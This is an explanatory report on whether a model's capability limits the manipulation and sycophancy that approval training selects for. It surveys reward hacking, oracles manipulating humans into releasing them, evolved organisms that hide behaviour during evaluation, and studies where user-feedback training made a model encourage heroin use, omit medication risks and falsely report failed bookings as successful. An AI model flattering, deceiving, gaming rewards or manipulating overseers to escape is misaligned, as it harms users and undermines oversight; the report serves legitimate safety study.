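# Does a model's capability limit the manipulation that training selects for?

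## What is manipulation by training selection?

Manipulation by training selection is influence that an AI model exerts on people because its training rewarded that influence. The model need not plan or understand the effect. The idea comes up mostly in discussions of answerers, which are models whose job is to answer questions. They include today's chat assistants and the "oracles" of older writing on AI safety, hypothetical machines of great intelligence that would only answer questions. Developers train most assistants partly on human approval, and people sometimes approve of an answer for bad reasons.

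### How approval training works

The technical name is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes its usual two stages. In the first, called pretraining, a developer trains a large network on a lot of data, typically by having it predict text. The network can then answer a question in a huge number of ways, some much more likely than others.

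The second stage changes those likelihoods. The developer samples several answers to a question from the model, and a rater scores them or picks the better of two. The rater may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user pressing a thumbs-up button. Because human rating is slow and expensive, the developer usually also trains a second network, the reward model, to imitate the raters' scores, and uses it to score many more answers than people could read. The developer then adjusts the original model to make highly scored answers more likely and poorly scored ones less likely. The cycle repeats with fresh answers from the adjusted model.

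In this report, "training selection" means this whole process. It resembles breeding, in which a farmer can get calmer dogs by keeping the calmest of each litter, even if neither the farmer nor the dogs understand temperament. Similarly, the update uses only the rater's score, not the reason the rater liked the answer.

Suppose a user pastes in a covering letter for a nursing job and asks whether it is any good. The letter never mentions the applicant's nursing registration, which the advertisement requires. One answer points this out. A second calls the letter warm and compelling and suggests a livelier opening line. The rater, who has only skimmed the advertisement, enjoys the compliments and gives the second answer five out of five and the first answer three. These scores are the proxy reward, which is what training maximises. The intended reward is the score the developers would give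 if they could judge each answer correctly and fully, and it would be higher for the first answer. The second answer is therefore an exploit, because it scores well on the proxy reward and badly on the intended one. It is also an example of rater-pleasing, which means winning approval by agreeing, flattering or reassuring when the answer is neither right nor helpful.

Most of the literature calls this reward hacking. Ngo and colleagues give two cases. In 2017, researchers used human feedback to train a controller to grab a ball with a claw. The controller instead learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to the human supervisors, so they rewarded it. Some years later, language models trained with RLHF produced text that scored very highly with their reward models but badly with human raters. The claw controller fooled people, not just a network,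 yet it is hard to believe that it had any notion of what a supervisor was. Training moved it towards the claw positions that earned more reward.

### With a plan and without one

In strategic manipulation, the more familiar kind, a model chooses to influence someone because it predicts the effect and the effect serves one of its goals. Ngo and colleagues count a model as planning towards goals if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. A strategic flatterer would compliment the nurse's letter because it had worked out that flattered users come back, which served one of its goals. A model shaped by selection could give the same compliment, word for word, because compliments scored well over many rounds of training.

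Selection can produce surprisingly artful behaviour without any planner. Ngo and colleagues mention a 2001 experiment on digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve inside a computer. Some evolved to recognise when the experimenters were evaluating them, stopped the unwanted behaviour during the evaluation, and resumed it afterwards. We would call this deceit in a person, but it evolved in the organisms because those that behaved this way survived the test.

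The two kinds are not always easy to tell apart in practice. The same paper lists matching an answer to the rater's stated opinions, whatever the truth, among the things a model might do once it has "situational awareness", meaning it can use knowledge about its own training and how its supervisors will react. But a model could also pick up the habit from scores alone. The two kinds differ in what they require. Strategic manipulation requires a goal and a decent forecast of other people's reactions, while selected manipulation, meaning influence that training rewarded, planned or not, requires only an answer that turns up now and then and raters who prefer it.

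### The worry about superhuman oracles

Writers on AI safety first worried about strategic manipulation. *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 article by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examined the proposal to confine a superintelligent system to being an "oracle", which could act on the world only by answering questions. It found that even this narrow approach presents considerable difficulties. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also discusses oracles, and one danger it describes is that an oracle could shade its answers to steer its questioners towards its own agenda.

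*Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to part of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, reproduces an old argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a question-answering machine, or oracle, must have goals of some kind. He argues that it must already be a powerful optimiser to pick a good answer out of all possible answers and to decide what to find out along the way. Bostrom allowed that an oracle could be a mere tool. He also pointed out that narrow superhuman oracles such as pocket calculators already exist, and nobody worries that they will manipulate people.

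*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) presents a small formal model of this worry, in which an oracle picks one output from a list. Most outputs end the episode, but at least one, labelled *e*, leads the humans to release the machine, which earns it the highest possible reward. Any intelligent oracle would pick *e*, provided it is knowledgeable and skilled enough to find it. This output might use feigned benevolence, blackmail or bribery, or it might consist of answers that gradually steer events towards the oracle's release. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can find *e* because they treat it as arbitrarily intelligent, reasoning that a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones.

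One could argue that today's question-answering systems are safe because they lack the skill to manipulate people who are on their guard. On this view, a system that steers a person through answers alone must predict how that person will react and find the words that produce the reaction, and doing this to someone who is on their guard takes superhuman skill. We call this the oracle threshold argument.

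Armstrong and O'Rourke do not draw that conclusion, and two of their remarks count against it. They mention games in which a human playing the oracle tried to talk a human supervisor into letting it out, and succeeded surprisingly often. The games were informal and the paper gives no figures, but if they deserve any weight, the threshold is well below superhuman capability. More fundamentally, they say that very weak manipulative oracles already exist in some sense, in the form of news aggregators that deliver stories reinforcing what the user thinks.

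### Where the score comes from

A news aggregator typically ranks stories by what earlier readers clicked on. If readers click on stories that flatter their opinions, the ranking shifts toward such stories. The first step of the threshold argument therefore looks doubtful, because the aggregator influences readers without making any forecast about them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's own remedy for the strategic oracle points in the same direction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives a plain account of the fault that the remedy addresses. If developers program an oracle to give the answer most likely to come true, and leave it a lot of freedom in phrasing, it may well settle on a phrasing that brings its own prediction about. The cure, called a counterfactual oracle, works through occasional "erasures". With some small probability nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system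 waits for the event, compares it with the prediction and pays out a reward. Whenever people do read the answer, the reward is zero. In symbols,

R = I · S(F, o),

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, I equals 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule that pays best, on average, for an honest estimate. The oracle does best by reporting the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the prediction. Swaying the reader earns it nothing.

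Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a toy economy of 26 fictional companies. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. When an erasure hid its forecast, each company earned a fixed profit. When the public saw the forecast, the company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast, so a company with a fixed profit of 6 and a published forecast of 6 earned 7.8. The network was trained only on erasures, and its error in predicting the fixed profits fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts did not reach zero, because publishing them changed the profits.

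They did not run the opposite case, in which the network trains on published forecasts, but we can calculate the result from their rule. A forecast of 6 produces an outcome of 7.8. If the network then forecasts 7.8, the outcome becomes 8.88, then about 9.53, and so on up to 10.5, where forecast and outcome agree. The network would then be perfectly accurate about a profit that its own forecasts had inflated by three quarters, and it would need only 128 units and no representation of investors to do so. Whether that counts as manipulation is debatable, since the network is only adjusting its forecasts toward a target that those forecasts keep moving, but it is certainly influence that training produced.

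The erasure scheme cuts the path by which people's reactions could affect the score, but leaves the oracle just as capable. For an assistant trained on approval, by contrast, the score is a reader's reaction or a reward model's imitation of one. Developers cannot simply replace approval training with the erasure scheme, because the scheme works only for questions that an automatic system can settle afterwards, and no such system can measure how good a covering letter is.

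Scoring predictions only for accuracy can still favour steering if the prediction affects the outcome. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, imagines an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A prediction of 90% is badly wrong because it triggers the care, which lowers the risk to 20%. The best-scoring prediction is exactly 70%, which withholds the care and leaves the patient at a 90% risk of dying. Hudson notes that ordinary gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment behind most model training, would not settle on this answer, and that the predictions would instead move back and forth across the threshold. But a predictor could still arrive at such an answer in other ways, and Hudson's list includes selection pressures outside gradient descent,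 such as economic competition or training that breeds from a population of models. In a market, customers also exert selection pressure when they drop the less agreeable product.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make selection central to their diagnosis of what goes wrong in AI training generally. Their theoretical paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, comes from LawZero, an AI safety organisation, and its collaborators. They suggest that pretraining on human text leads models to imitate human drives, and that RLHF then rewards outputs for their effects on evaluators' preferences. They hypothesise that together these create "a selection pressure toward outputs which implicitly steer the world".

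Bengio and colleagues' remedy is a predictor whose training is "consequence-invariant". It learns from a fixed body of data, and nothing that happens after anyone uses its predictions may feed back into the training. Even choosing between two saved versions of the model by how well each had performed in use would break the rule. They reason that undirected behaviour almost never reaches some harms, so a process that finds them reliably must have had some signal that it was getting closer. They express this as an upper bound of C × R on the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with the same training loss. C is the factor by which training can multiply that share, and withholding the signal is supposed to keep it small. If the share were one in a million and the factor ten, the chance would be at most one in a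 hundred thousand.

Approval training supplies this kind of signal for anything that sways raters. The bound does not prove the converse, that training with such a signal will find dangerous behaviour, and it covers only harms that require many coordinated errors. Still, Bengio and colleagues shift the question from how clever the answerer is, which is the focus of the threshold argument, to what its training rewards.

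### Two positions

Defenders of a capability limit can accept all of this about feedback but object that selection only raises the probability of answers the model already samples. A model's repertoire is the set of answers it produces often enough for training to find and reinforce. A model that cannot keep track of what a user believes will practically never produce an answer fitted to that belief, and a rater cannot reward an answer that never appears. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, is limited in a similar way. It would still score best by escaping, but it can only pick from a short list of answers that does not include *e*. A weak model's repertoire acts as such a list, without anyone having to write it. Under approval training, that repertoire includes praise, agreement and a confident tone, which a careful reader can notice and a developer can penalise.

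A more capable model also produces strategic omissions and arguments tailored to one reader's anxieties, and training can reinforce these tactics only once the model produces them. Ngo and colleagues expect something similar for models that have information about their own training. Early reward hacking may be crude and easy to detect, but after supervisors have penalised what they caught, they will struggle to tell a better-behaved model from one with subtler exploits. On this view, the oracle writers were right to fear the more capable answerers, but wrong to tie manipulation to a plan. Capability determines when any serious risk begins, but each update changes what the model samples next, so how much its current repertoire limits what training can select is partly a mathematical question.

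Opponents reply that sophistication is the wrong thing to measure. An exploit has, by definition, already won approval from a rater who was in the conversation, even if it looks crude to an outsider reading the transcript. A model can flatter and agree with people without a theory of anyone's mind. Flattery is common in training text, so even a weak model often produces such answers, and training should start reinforcing them early. Experiments can settle whether small models do learn harmful versions from user feedback. Opponents conclude that the risk is present from the start and that greater capability changes its size and kind.

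The amount of harm depends largely on who reads the answer and how many people do. Bengio and colleagues cite sycophancy, the usual word for rater-pleasing in language models, as a form of misalignment that already exists and can hurt psychologically vulnerable users by validating dangerous beliefs or plans. The nurse with the flattered letter loses an interview at worst. Someone who asks whether to stop taking their medication could lose much more from the same warm agreement, even if the answer is no cleverer.

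## Can selection find what a model cannot already produce?

The case for a capability limit rests on the point that raters cannot reward an answer the model never gives, which is hard to dispute. But it also assumes that the model's repertoire stays much the same during training and contains only tactics the model is clever enough to devise, and both assumptions are doubtful. The argument still has some mathematical support, which shows roughly how rare an answer must be for selection to miss it.

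### How rare is too rare?

Suppose a model produces some exploit with probability p each time it answers. Over N independent answers, the chance that the exploit turns up at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The term in brackets is the chance that a single answer is not the exploit, and raising it to the power N gives the chance that none of the N answers is. The probability p must include every wording of the same tactic, because any exact paragraph is extremely unlikely.

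Whether training finds an exploit depends as much on the number of answers sampled as on the model. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew 8 answers to each of 128 questions at every step of some training runs, or 1,024 answers per step. An exploit that a model produces once in a thousand answers has a 0.8% chance of appearing among 8 answers to one question, but a 64% chance of appearing somewhere in a step of that size. Over a thousand such steps, a one-in-a-million exploit also has a 64% chance of appearing, while a one-in-a-billion exploit has only a 0.1% chance.

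A model's repertoire depends partly on the developer's budget. An assistant that learns from the ratings of millions of users effectively has a larger repertoire than the same model in a small laboratory experiment. The formula gives only the chance that selection starts. A single appearance of an exploit rarely has much effect, because one rating barely changes the model and the rater may not like the exploit.

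### How far reward can lift a rare answer

Developers often add a penalty to stop the model drifting too far from where it began. Training then maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β · Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

Here y is a possible answer to a fixed question, π₀(y) is the probability that the model gave that answer before this training, π(y) is the probability afterwards, and r(y) is the answer's score. The first sum is the average score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far training has moved the distribution of answers, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that movement.

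*Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the best possible π in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to one, so at the optimum no small shift of probability from one answer to another can raise J. That happens when r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) has the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β),

where π* is the optimal spread of answers and ∝ means that we still have to divide by a constant to make the probabilities add up to one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same formula and notes that this optimum is unique.

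An exploit with a starting probability of 0.001 has odds of 1 to 999. If all the other answers get the same score and the exploit scores 5β higher, training multiplies those odds by e⁵, about 148, and the exploit's probability rises to about 13%. With an advantage of 10β, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the probability reaches about 96%. An answer that starts ten times rarer needs only about 2.3β of extra reward to end up equally common.

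*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the original model as a prior belief about which answers are good, and the reward as evidence that updates it. The update multiplies each answer's prior probability, so it can revise a small probability but not one that is exactly zero.

Language models do not assign exact zeros, so this does not prove the capability limit. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that the softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, gives every word-piece a positive chance at every step. Every finite answer that the generation rules permit therefore has a positive chance too. Even a very weak model could in principle write a brilliant piece of manipulation, though it would take an enormous number of attempts.

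Such answers are hard to learn because training must sample them first. An exploit with an initial probability of one in a trillion and an advantage of 30β would have a probability of about 91% at the optimum. But the optimum is calculated over every possible answer, while a real training run learns only from the answers it samples. The thousand steps above would have about a one-in-a-million chance of sampling this exploit even once.

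The formula is also an idealisation of training practice. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a set distance. It also mentions a finding that penalised training gets more proxy reward for a given amount of drift but no more true reward, which is a concern if the proxy is human approval.

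### A narrow repertoire can make a flawed score harmless

A second mathematical argument for the limit uses a definition from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) and does not involve rare answers. The paper calls a proxy reward "hackable" if some change of behaviour would raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Whether such a change exists depends on which behaviours are available.

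They use the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values all three rooms equally, but the proxy counts only the attic. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic alone, the proxy rises from 0 to 1 and the true reward falls from 2 to 1. If the robot's battery lasts for only one room, it can clean the attic, clean one of the other rooms, or do nothing. Switching to the attic then never leaves the owner worse off, even though the proxy is the same.

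Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for any finite set of behaviours that are not all alike and any true reward, there is an unhackable proxy that ranks the behaviours differently from the true reward and still ranks some above others. A defender of the capability limit would hope for this result, but nothing guarantees that human approval is one of these proxies.

The guarantee also disappears once behaviour can be random. Suppose the one-room robot cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing. It earns 0.5 on both scores. A robot that always cleans the bedroom earns nothing on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the robot that does less work higher. Skalse and colleagues show that when every random mixture of actions is available, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank behaviours exactly as the true reward does or rank them all equally.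 Language models generate words by random sampling, so their situation is closer to this one. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking. But the example suggests that even a weak system can score higher on a proxy while earning less true reward, and that it may do so by doing less work, where a stronger system would use a cleverer strategy.

### What happens between rounds

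Approval training usually runs for many rounds, and each new round starts with the exploit more common than before. Suppose each round multiplies the odds of an exploit by e² (about 7.4). An exploit that starts at 0.1% reaches 0.7% after one round, 5% after two, 29% after three and 75% after four. A developer who reads fifty answers after each round would probably see nothing at first and a serious problem two or three rounds later, so a steady rise in the odds can look like a threshold.

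This compounding requires the penalty to measure drift from the latest model. If it always measures drift from the original model, repeating the training does not change the optimum. Some developers reset the reference point from time to time to keep a long run from stalling. Four rounds with a fresh reference and an advantage of 2β each have the same effect as one round with an advantage of 8β, so the resets amount to a weaker penalty. An output that starts with a probability of exactly zero still has zero probability after the resets.

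The formula assumes that training can raise or lower the probability of each answer independently. In a neural network, all answers come from the same weights, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probability of many others. If raters reward answers that praise covering letters, the model will probably praise business plans more too, even if nobody has rated an answer about a business plan. If they reward praise in some answers and the omission of bad news in others, the model may start to combine the two, which it almost never did before.

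Training can therefore expand the range of behaviors a model can produce. How much training can expand it is an empirical question, which researchers have mostly debated using mathematics problems.

### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen the base model?

In these experiments a program scores the answers, typically by checking the final number in a maths problem or by running the model's code. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large k estimates how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

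*Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that the measure is imperfect. Yue and colleagues concede that if k, the number of attempts, were astronomically large, even random word-pieces would solve every problem. A model can also reach the right number through bad reasoning.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts per problem grew to tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. To check for lucky guesses,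 Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest questions in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The original model solved 25 of these questions, and for 24 of them it produced at least one sound line of reasoning.

They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model produce good solutions more often without giving it new ones. Researchers call this "sharpening". If approval training works the same way, a model's capability probably does limit the manipulation that training selects for.

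ProRL, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, argues the opposite. They ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual and argued that the trained model could then solve some problems that the original model could not, even with extensive sampling. Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, then tested its models on 3,404 questions, with up to 16,384 attempts at some of them. The later ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model had missed, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. On one hard graph-colouring task, an earlier ProRL model was right at the first attempt 96% of the time, against 12% for its starting model. Both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts, so the starting model could already solve the task. On three other tasks, the earlier ProRL model stayed ahead however many attempts the two models were given in the tests, so a few of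 the gains may be abilities that the starting model lacked.

The results from 2026 have not settled the matter. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared 14 pairs of original and further-trained models on tasks that require using tools over several turns, such as shopping on a simulated website. They expected these tasks to be a hard test for the sharpening view, because web text contains few examples of such behaviour. Yet in 36 of 42 comparisons, the original models gained more from repeated attempts than the further-trained ones. On the shopping task, the largest Gemma 4 model solved over 85% of the tasks in 128 attempts before further training and 56% afterwards.

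Training raised the share of tasks that this model always solved from none to 26%, and the share that it never solved from 12.4% to 44%. If exploits follow the same pattern, a model that uses a tactic now and then will tend to end up using it either consistently or not at all. The comparison is imperfect because Oh and colleagues gave the original models a helpful prompt and interpreted their tool calls leniently, and because the developers of the trained models had also used methods other than reinforcement learning.

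They found that the original 4-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model had not overtaken its trained version on the shopping task after 128 attempts, whereas the 31-billion-parameter model did so after about 3. Larger models seem to produce more varied solutions within a few samples. This supports the idea that there is more to select from in a capable model.

Bangera and Gupta (2026) also defend sharpening in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, but their results fit poorly with the claim that training narrows what a model can reach. Over 13 checkpoints, a 1-billion-parameter model's pass@256 on GSM8K rose slightly, from 94.5% to 96.9%. On harder maths questions, however, Wu and colleagues found that a model of the same size and family began solving 83 questions after training and stopped solving 104.

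Several experiments are now clear evidence against pure sharpening. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a small model's accuracy on competition problems from 10.00% to 19.32%. Sharpening the original model, by making its likely answers even likelier, did not consistently reproduce the gain. The reward must have favoured some choices that the original model did not.

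The best-controlled evidence is in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026). They built an artificial language in which they knew every rule and trained a small network on single-rule steps. They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to one target symbol. In the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more space than the network had, so it could succeed only by taking shortcuts. The reward depended on the format and the final symbol, not on the steps between.

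Before reinforcement learning, the network solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had begun to merge steps, so if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the trained network goes straight from "bae" to "a" without writing "bc". These merged steps started to spread only after about 5,000 rounds of training, once the single steps had become reliable.

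Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar pattern in a pretrained language model with 4 billion parameters, which they trained to simplify logic circuits. The model correctly applied one shortcut on 7 of 9 test circuits, although no demonstration contained it and no training problem required it. So an update can carry over to answers that nobody has rewarded.

The starting model still mattered a lot. When Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a network on the same kind of steps but rarely in unbroken sequences, it never reliably learned to merge them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a 1-billion-parameter language model. After learning the component skills separately and then training on their combination with reinforcement learning, the model scored 36.93% on a test of unfamiliar cases. A version trained instead on worked examples of the combined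 task scored 10.46%.

Partial credit can also get selection started when a model never succeeds. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) studies programming tasks on which every attempt fails, so all attempts score zero and provide no signal for the update. The model began to improve when it received partial credit for each test that a program passed. This soon stopped helping, but after training switched back to the all-or-nothing score, the model suddenly found the key strategy and went from solving almost nothing to solving almost everything.

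Approval ratings give partial credit. A rater can give three stars to a clumsy compliment and four to a slightly better one, and each small improvement makes the next easier to find. Training gets no partial credit from a maths problem that no attempt solves. The maths results may therefore understate how far approval training can expand what a model can produce. This is an inference from how the scores work, and none of these experiments involved manipulation.

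On balance, the evidence suggests that a model's capability loosely limits what training can select for. Ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at producing what it could already produce, and where it goes further, it builds on skills the model already had. But sharpening, which only makes existing behaviour more frequent, would be enough to cause problems. In the worked example above, an exploit went from one answer in a thousand to 96% of answers without the model learning any new behaviour.

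### Raters choose from what the model offers

Under the capability limit, what a model can already produce restrains selection, but those outputs can also mislead the raters. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how a model's own samples can cause approval training to reinforce something that no rater wanted.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions containing the words "can you" in two ways. About half of its answers were good and mentioned "AI", whether or not AI was relevant. The rest were poorer and didn't use the word. They then sampled four answers to each of 5,120 questions, had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and kept the best and worst of each four as a training pair.

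When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the model under training rarely produced a good answer without the word. In 41.21% of the pairs, the preferred answer contained it and the rejected one did not, while the reverse was true in only 0.12%. Human raters' choices showed the same imbalance. A reward model trained on the pairs learned to favour the word itself, and further training raised the share of answers containing it from 19.4% to 100%.

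A simpler test dropped both the "can you" trigger and the final round of training. Hahm and colleagues sampled N answers from a model of this kind and let the reward model pick the best one. The sampling formula gives the chance that at least one of the N answers contains the word, which is the most that selection could achieve. The measured rates come fairly close to that ceiling:

| Answers sampled (N) | Chance that at least one contains the word | Share of chosen answers containing it |
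|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 70.2% | 65.0% |
| 4 | 91.1% | 81.6% |
| 8 | 99.2% | 93.6% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 97.2% |

An unwanted word is only annoying, but the method also worked with sexist claims, populist and militarist propaganda, and plugs for Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike. The unwanted content does not have to be strongly linked to quality. Picking the best of 16 answers tripled the share containing "AI", from 11.0% to 33.2%, even when those answers were only slightly better than the rest. The share did not rise when they were no better.

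Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and bias into their model, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. It might, for example, if a model's warmest answers also tend to be its most thorough. Raters who want thoroughness would then also select for warmth, and perhaps for flattery. This could happen even if no rater is gullible and the model is unaware of its training.

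In their results, the effect also did not compound at a constant rate. They collected fresh answers from the trained model, added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model on all of them, and restarted training from the original model. The second and third rounds amplified the word about as much as the first. By the fifth round the effect had weakened considerably, because almost every new answer already contained the word and the new comparisons could no longer favour answers with it over answers without it. The quality of the answers also improved more slowly.

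The unwanted trait can also pass to another model. Hahm and colleagues trained two smaller models, in which the word had no link with quality, against reward models built from the tainted comparisons. The word's rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. These increases are modest, but they show that a model's own outputs are not the only influence on what its training favours.

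Copying is a more direct way for a model to gain new abilities. Yue and colleagues found that "distillation", in which a smaller model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, extends the range of problems the smaller model can solve. A weak model could acquire persuasive tactics it would never have found alone in the same way. It could also learn them from its pretraining text, which presumably includes sales scripts and begging letters by skilled writers.

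### Producing a tactic without understanding it

A model can produce a tactic without understanding it. Skalse and colleagues mention a circuit that evolved in a 2002 experiment. It had no oscillator of its own and instead picked up radio signals from oscillators in nearby computers. It could do this without any concept of radio because the selection process kept whatever worked.

In approval training, much of the relevant knowledge is in the scores. In the KL formula, the starting probabilities, π₀(y), come from the model, and the scores, r(y), come from the raters. The scores reflect what raters worry about, what they skim over and how they like to be addressed, and the model can adapt to all of this without representing any of it. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so a hundred thousand choices carry at most 100,000 bits, about as much as 2,000 words of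 plain text. Much of that will be noise and repetition, but the rest could still include a good deal of information about how to persuade people.

Abdulsalam and colleagues describe how selection picks out what works in a common training method that compares several answers to the same question. Suppose raters approve of 6 answers out of 16, and 5 of those 6 mention the reader's courage, while only 2 of the other 10 do. The update will make mentions of courage more likely, because it makes anything more likely that is more common among the approved answers than among the rest. It does this without identifying which sentence earned the approval.

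Selection can produce tactics that seem to require cunning by reinforcing a model's mistakes, and weak models make many of them. In the earlier example of the nurse's covering letter that never mentions her registration, a weak model will sometimes point out the gap and sometimes miss it through incompetence. If raters who have skimmed the advertisement give higher scores to the answers that don't mention the gap, training will turn an accidental omission into a regular one. The result looks like a strategic omission and misleads the reader just as badly, even though the model could not explain that people seldom notice a missing fact and may not even detect that one is missing.

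One limit of selection without understanding is that it struggles to find tactics that work only as a whole. If a manipulation takes six moves and the model makes each independently with a probability of one in ten, the full sequence appears about once in a million answers. If each move wins a little approval on its own, training can build up the sequence one move at a time. But if the first five moves put the reader off and only the sixth wins approval, selection will remove them long before it finds the complete tactic. A model that can plan could accept the early losses because it could foresee the gain.

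The other limit applies to tactics that must vary by reader. Training on scores can teach a model to flatter anxious people and argue with confident ones only if the model can detect some difference in what they write. This may not require much capability, however, since a fairly small model can learn from user feedback which users to target.

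## How capable must a model be to learn harmful rater-pleasing?

A language model with 2 billion parameters, tiny by the standards of commercial assistants, can learn harmful rater-pleasing. The evidence comes from an early demonstration, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which examined what would happen if a developer trained an assistant on its own users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down instead of on scores from paid annotators. Developers have good reasons to try this, because users' ratings are free and satisfied users come back. The conference version (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports the same experiments in slightly more detail. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters that had already been safety-trained.

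### Four situations and a simulated user

Williams and colleagues built four environments, or types of conversation:

- In therapy-talk, a user describes a temptation such as drinking, gambling or theft, and some users want approval for giving in.
- In political-questions, the user asks for an opinion in words that give away their own.
- In action-advice, the user is undecided about something risky, such as taking up smoking or skipping medication. The user then makes a choice and reports back.
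- In booking-assistance, the user wants a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or an event ticket. The booking tool always returns an error, which the user cannot see.

Another model wrote about 128,000 opening situations, so the assistant never met the same one twice.

A second copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rather than a person, simulated the user and scored each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini did this in action-advice, where Llama was not realistic enough. The rater's instructions described the user's preferences. In conversations about overspending, these could include wanting the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. In booking-assistance, they included a dislike of errors. Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" if a model can win their positive feedback by harmful means.

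In each round of training, the current model held a batch of conversations and the simulated users rated them. The top sixteenth counted as thumbs-up, the bottom sixteenth counted as thumbs-down, and the rest were not used. In most runs a batch had 160 conversations per environment, so a sixteenth was ten. The update used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which can learn from good and bad examples without pairing them. The rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising.

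This procedure always selects the ten best answers, even if all 160 are responsible. If every user wants permission to drink, those ten are the answers that discourage drinking least.

### What the training selected

Before this training, the model behaved well almost everywhere, apart from some cases in action-advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The simulated users' average ratings rose as follows:

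| Environment | Before training | After training on that environment |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk, all users gameable | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking-assistance | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Action-advice | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Political-questions | 6.76 | 9.62 |

The ratings used as the proxy reward measure only how pleased the users were. To measure harm, Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade the transcripts, except in action-advice, where they counted how often the simulated user took the risky action. The transcripts show the kinds of answers that pleased the users. When a chef who had survived an overdose asked whether to take heroin before a food critic's visit, the model called it a great idea. It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of immunosuppressants would probably be fine, and it congratulated a couple on their successful booking when the restaurant's reservation system was down.

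Some of these answers were more manipulative than others. The chef was already leaning towards heroin and the model agreed with him, which is the simplest form of rater-pleasing. With undecided users like the transplant patient, the model learned to leave out the risks, which made the simulated users more likely to go ahead. Those who did then reported a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly.

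Training got there surprisingly quickly. If "a few rounds" means five, that is 800 conversations in one environment. If the original model recommended heroin once in a million answers, it had only a 0.08% chance of doing so at least once in that many. Training therefore probably reached such answers in small steps, first favouring the mildest warnings, then answers with no warning, then encouragement. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest that KTO may be good at picking up how subtle changes to harmless answers raise the reward. This supports the earlier suggestion that approval ratings give partial credit, which lets selection reach answers the original model would almost never give.

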